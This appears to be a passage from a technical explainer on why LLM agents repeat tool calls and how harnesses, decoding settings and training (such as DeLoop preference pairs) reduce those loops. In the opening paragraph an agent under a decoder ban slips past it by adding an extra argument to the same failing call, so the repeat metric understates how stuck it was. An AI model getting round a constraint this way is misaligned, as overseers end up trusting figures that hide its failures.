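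The unit-conversion task shows why fewer repeats didn't lead to more solved tasks. With the standard transcript, the agent made the same invalid `write_file` call five times. With the ban, it made the call once, then four more times with an extra `error` argument, which it filled with pieces of the error message. The repeat rate for this run was zero, yet the agent made the same mistake at every step. Sorting the arguments before counting wouldn't detect these repeats, because the extra argument makes each call different. The 8% in the table therefore understates how often the agent was stuck.

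The description prevents only the repeats that come from copying, so it makes sense to combine it with the ban. With the description in place, the ban still blocked tokens about half as often as it did with the standard transcript. Gumaan doesn't recommend using the ban alone.

### Repetition penalties, temperature and noise

Many model servers offer a simpler setting, the repetition penalty. It typically divides the score of each token that has already appeared by a constant such as 1.2 if the score is positive, and multiplies the score by that constant if it is negative. This makes all tokens that have appeared less likely, not just those in a failed call.

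A repetition penalty is a poor fit for tool calls, which have to reuse braces, quotation marks and field names. If the correct quotation mark has a score of 12 and an unused alternative has 10.5, dividing by a penalty of 1.2 lowers the quotation mark's score to 10, below the alternative's. Constrained decoding would protect the format, but not the content. The office agent's task already contains "Bergmann", so the penalty could make the model less likely to write that name in the corrected search as well as in the failed one.

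Chen and colleagues tried a penalty of 1.2 on Qwen3-8B in CodeGym, with summaries at the 4,096-token limit. The loop rate rose from 57.3% to 65.7%, but the share of tasks solved also rose, from 25.1% to 29.0%. A temperature of 0.7 had a similar effect. In both cases the agent took about two more steps per task, which gave it more chances to loop.

Raising the temperature may work better if the harness does it only when a loop is likely. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, found that agents working in a command line become more predictable long before they start to repeat themselves. They measured this as entropy:

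entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here each p is the probability of one possible choice. Two equally likely choices have an entropy of 0.69 nats. If one of the two has a probability of 0.99, the entropy falls to 0.06 nats. The entropy of the agents' actions drifted away from that of normal runs tens to hundreds of turns before the first repetition. A harness with access to the model's log-probabilities can detect this drift during a run by statistically comparing recent actions with actions from runs that didn't loop.

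The researchers then tested two ways to intervene:

| Model | Loop rate, no intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summary of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

The reductions are modest for the smaller model, but they suggest that summaries aren't always harmful, even though summaries made most of the agents in CodeGym loop more. Timing may explain the difference. The CodeGym harness summarized when the transcript reached a fixed length, whereas a summary triggered by the agent getting stuck replaces a transcript that is probably already full of similar actions. This is only a guess, because the tasks and the definitions of a loop also differ.

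Changing what the agent observes can break loops too. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) tested GPT-4o on a simulated version of a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which block others in ways the agent has to discover. GPT-4o chose which part to move and then read a report of the result. With a set probability, the software reported the opposite of what had happened. GPT-4o solved 23.3% of the puzzles when every report was true and about 66%, or 2.85 times as many, when 40% were false.

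Without noise, about 80% of attempts repeated a sequence of at least three actions. That share was about a quarter lower at the 40% noise level, and conditions with fewer loops generally had higher success. The false reports may have helped because a blocked part leaves the puzzle unchanged, so an agent given accurate reports reads the same description again and makes the same choice. This fits Gumaan's conclusion that the context has to change after a failure. But each noise level had only 30 attempts, and Zenkri and Brock call the reduction in loops a candidate explanation for the higher success, since they didn't vary looping independently of the noise.

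False reports are hardly a practical remedy. If the harness wrongly reported to the office agent that a message had failed, the agent might send Dana the agenda twice.

### Refusing or flagging repeated calls

A harness can also leave the decoder alone and check each call after the model has written it. Chen and colleagues compared several such checks with training, using Qwen3-8B with summaries on the same 300 CodeGym tasks:

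| Method | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Refuse repeated calls | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Reflexion when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a loop penalty | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Preference training on the agent's own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
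| The same, with pairs from other environments | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

The blocker in the second row refuses any call the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. Its loop rate of 46.7% includes the refused calls. Among the calls that ran, the rate was 5.7%, about as low as after training.

The blocker barely changed the agent's behavior, which neither figure shows. In 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it, the agent proposed a call it had already made. The model still had to write every refused call in full, so the blocker kept repeated calls from running but saved no model computation. Blocking can help when a repeated call would cost money or send a message, but it doesn't help an agent that is wasting its steps.

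Neither a plain reminder nor Reflexion, a method in which the model criticizes its own work before it acts again, made a noticeable difference to Qwen3-8B. Reminders had mixed results with newer coding agents. Yang and colleagues' software, ToolPulse, sent the agent a message after three identical calls in a row. The agent stopped promptly after 80 of the 164 messages, but in 60 of those 80 cases it started repeating itself again later in the same run.

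Exact repetition was rare in these agents. Three identical calls in a row occurred in only 34 of the 1,080 runs with ToolPulse. In a pilot study without reminders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated a call immediately on three occasions, and each time it moved on without help. Yang and colleagues therefore chose to intervene only after a third identical call. A reminder that comes too early can do harm. In one pilot task where a testing tool was missing, an agent without a reminder installed it, while the agent that was reminded about the error began by trying to write code to work around the problem.

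### Checks for other written rules

Harnesses can use the same approach for rules unrelated to repetition. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turned the written instructions for a software project into checks that run as ordinary code. For example, if the instructions forbid a command, a small program blocks it and returns an error message that names the rule.

In a test of GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks, 88.3% of the final code changes broke none of the rules when the agent had the checks, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt and 50.3% when a second language model criticized the changes. The agent with the checks also fixed slightly more bugs, 57.3% compared with 53.0% with the prompt alone.

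The comparison is biased toward the checks, because the code that gave the agent feedback also scored the results. People who reviewed a sample of the violations the checks had found in existing code agreed with about 83% of them. Even so, the checks on commands left no violations, which instructions alone rarely achieve.

These command checks couldn't enforce a repetition constraint as they stand, because each one receives the current command, its arguments and the environment, but no list of earlier commands. A developer would have to add a log of those commands for the checks to read.

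*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of progress outside the model. It divides a task into stages and runs each stage with only its own instructions and tools. Separate software then looks for the files the stage should have produced. If any are missing, the software adds a list of them to the prompt and runs the stage again, up to a limit. The agent can't mark its own work as finished or return to a finished stage, but it can still repeat a call within a stage.

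The method suits rules that software can check from evidence the agent leaves behind. For example, software can check "never repeat a call that has failed" using a log of calls and results. Huang and colleagues claim that compliance with such rules doesn't depend on the length of the context. According to their formula, an agent with m checks complies at a rate of (1 − δ)^m, where δ is the chance that a check goes wrong. With 20 checks that each go wrong 1% of the time, the rate is 82%.

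The StateGate experiment was a single security audit. StateGate found the hidden flaw, and three other setups missed it. One of those three produced 25,232 readable source files but analyzed only 19, while StateGate produced 178 and analyzed them all. The setup that left most of its files unread is a good example of an agent doing a step without using the result, but one task can't show how reliable StateGate is.

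### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues got much lower loop rates by changing the model. Their method, DeLoop, uses the agent's own runs to build pairs of actions, one to avoid and one to prefer:

1. Run the agent on training tasks and flag each loop.
2. Take the context just before the repeated call.
3. Record the repeated call as the rejected action.
4. Record as the chosen action the first later action in the same run that is neither a loop nor the same call.

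In the server-counting task, the rejected action is the repeated search, and the chosen action is the agent's later step of marking the server it kept finding as visited. A loop that the agent never escapes yields no pair. The method doesn't require information about whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6% of the pairs came from failed runs.

Training then uses direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model to make this loss smaller:

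loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the chosen action − gain of the rejected action))

The gain is the change in an action's log-probability since training began, σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant, set here to 0.05. At the start both gains are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. In one training run, the average log-probability of the chosen actions went from −44.0 to −51.1, a gain of −7.1. For the rejected actions it went from −40.6 to −132.6, a gain of −92.0. The difference between the gains is 84.9. Multiplying it by β gives about 4.2, so the loss is −log σ(4.2), or about 0.01.

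Training made both the repeated calls and the recorded actions that escaped the loop less likely, but it reduced the repeated calls far more, so the model learned mainly what to avoid. At 250 points where the original agent had looped, the share of greedy next actions that repeated the call fell from 15.6% to 6.0%, while the share that matched the recorded escape hardly changed. The agent ended the task at 24.0% of these points, up from 3.6%.

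The drop in the loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% is partly due to shorter runs, because an agent that stops after 4.7 steps has fewer chances to loop than one that takes 15. Among runs of 6 to 10 steps, the rate fell from 33.2% to 13.1%, and among runs of 11 to 20 steps, from 69.1% to 29.2%. Both are reductions by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 9.4 overall. The comparison isn't perfect, since the trained agent's long runs may come from unusually hard tasks.

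Stopping early didn't lower the agent's success rate overall. On 164 tasks that the trained agent finished in four steps or fewer on average, it solved 30.1%. The original agent solved the same share of those tasks but took 13 steps on average, so most of its extra steps achieved nothing.

Both the chosen and the rejected action in each training pair matter. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the chosen actions, it still looped in 37.7% of runs. When they kept the rejected actions but replaced each chosen action with a random one from the same history, the loop rate was 41.9%. When they paired random actions from the agent's runs without regard to loops, training didn't help.

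Reinforcement learning can use the same signal. In the version in the table, the model writes several candidate next actions, and training lowers the probability of those that would be loops. This reduced the loop rate to 15.0%. A single reward at the end of each run left it at 47.3%, presumably because that doesn't indicate which action was the mistake.

The larger models gained more than a lower loop rate:

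| Model | Loop rate, before → after | Tasks solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |

Training recovered most of the success that the two Qwen models lost when the harness began summarizing their transcripts. Adding pairs from other environments raised Qwen3-8B's success rate to 30.3%, close to the 31.7% it reached with its full history.

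The benefit outside CodeGym was less consistent. In AppWorld, the version of Qwen3-8B trained on mixed pairs looped in 40.9% of runs instead of 73.7%, but it solved 5.8% of tasks instead of 7.0%. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it still looped in 83.5% of runs. Removing loops helps little if the agent can't do the task anyway. The training didn't seem to weaken other abilities, and the model followed the checkable instructions in IFEval as well as before.

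Training requires access to the model's weights, or a provider willing to train the model. A developer who has access to the weights can also add the blocker. With both training and the blocker, Qwen3-8B ran a repeated call in only 1.3% of tasks and solved 27.7% of all tasks.

### When repeating a call is right

Every method so far needs a definition of unwanted repetition, and no simple definition is right in every case. Nearly 30% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls in CodeGym returned something new, usually because the agent had changed something between calls. A blocker that returns the old result would mislead the agent in those cases. A decoder ban that covers only failed calls, like Gumaan's, would be less of a problem, but it would still prevent a retry after a dropped connection.

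Chen and colleagues avoid the first problem by counting a repeated call as a loop only if its result is also the same. However, an agent waiting for a long job to finish may correctly check its status five times and read "still running" each time, and their definition would count the last four checks as loops. The definition would also miss an agent that makes the same useless call forever if the result includes the current time, because every result would be different.

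Training on such labels can also reduce useful repetition. At 80 points where a retry was reasonable, the original Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 51.7% of samples and the trained model in 36.1%. At points where it had looped, the trained model repeated the call in only 8.3% of samples. It therefore kept some ability to tell the two situations apart, but it repeated calls less often in both than the original model did.

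A rule about exact repeats also misses agents that keep making slightly different versions of the same call, like Granite with its invented column names. Flagging these near copies too may cause false alarms. In CodeGym, near copies were slightly more common in runs that succeeded with the full history, probably because trying similar calls is a normal way to explore. ToolPulse's detector for sequences of similar actions gave 1,841 warnings, and a language model that reviewed them judged 700 to be false alarms.

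It is more promising to take into account what has happened since the last attempt. One of ToolPulse's rules warns an agent about a repeated error only if it hasn't changed the program or its environment in between. For the office agent, a developer could write rules for each tool and type of error:

| What happened | Allow the same call again? |
|---|---|
| `find_contact` found nobody called "Dana" | only after someone has changed the address book |
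| `read_file` lost its connection | yes, after a pause and up to a fixed number of times |
| `send_message` lost its connection | only after checking that the message didn't arrive |
| `list_events` worked, and the agent then added a meeting | yes |
| `read_file` worked, and the file hasn't changed | no, if the text is still in the context |

The harness can enforce all of these rules by refusing the call or removing it from the list of permitted actions. The developer has to specify which errors are temporary and which actions change the data another tool reads, and usually has that information when writing the tools. The last rule should not apply if the harness has replaced the file's text with a summary. In that case, the harness should let the agent read the file again or return the stored text itself.
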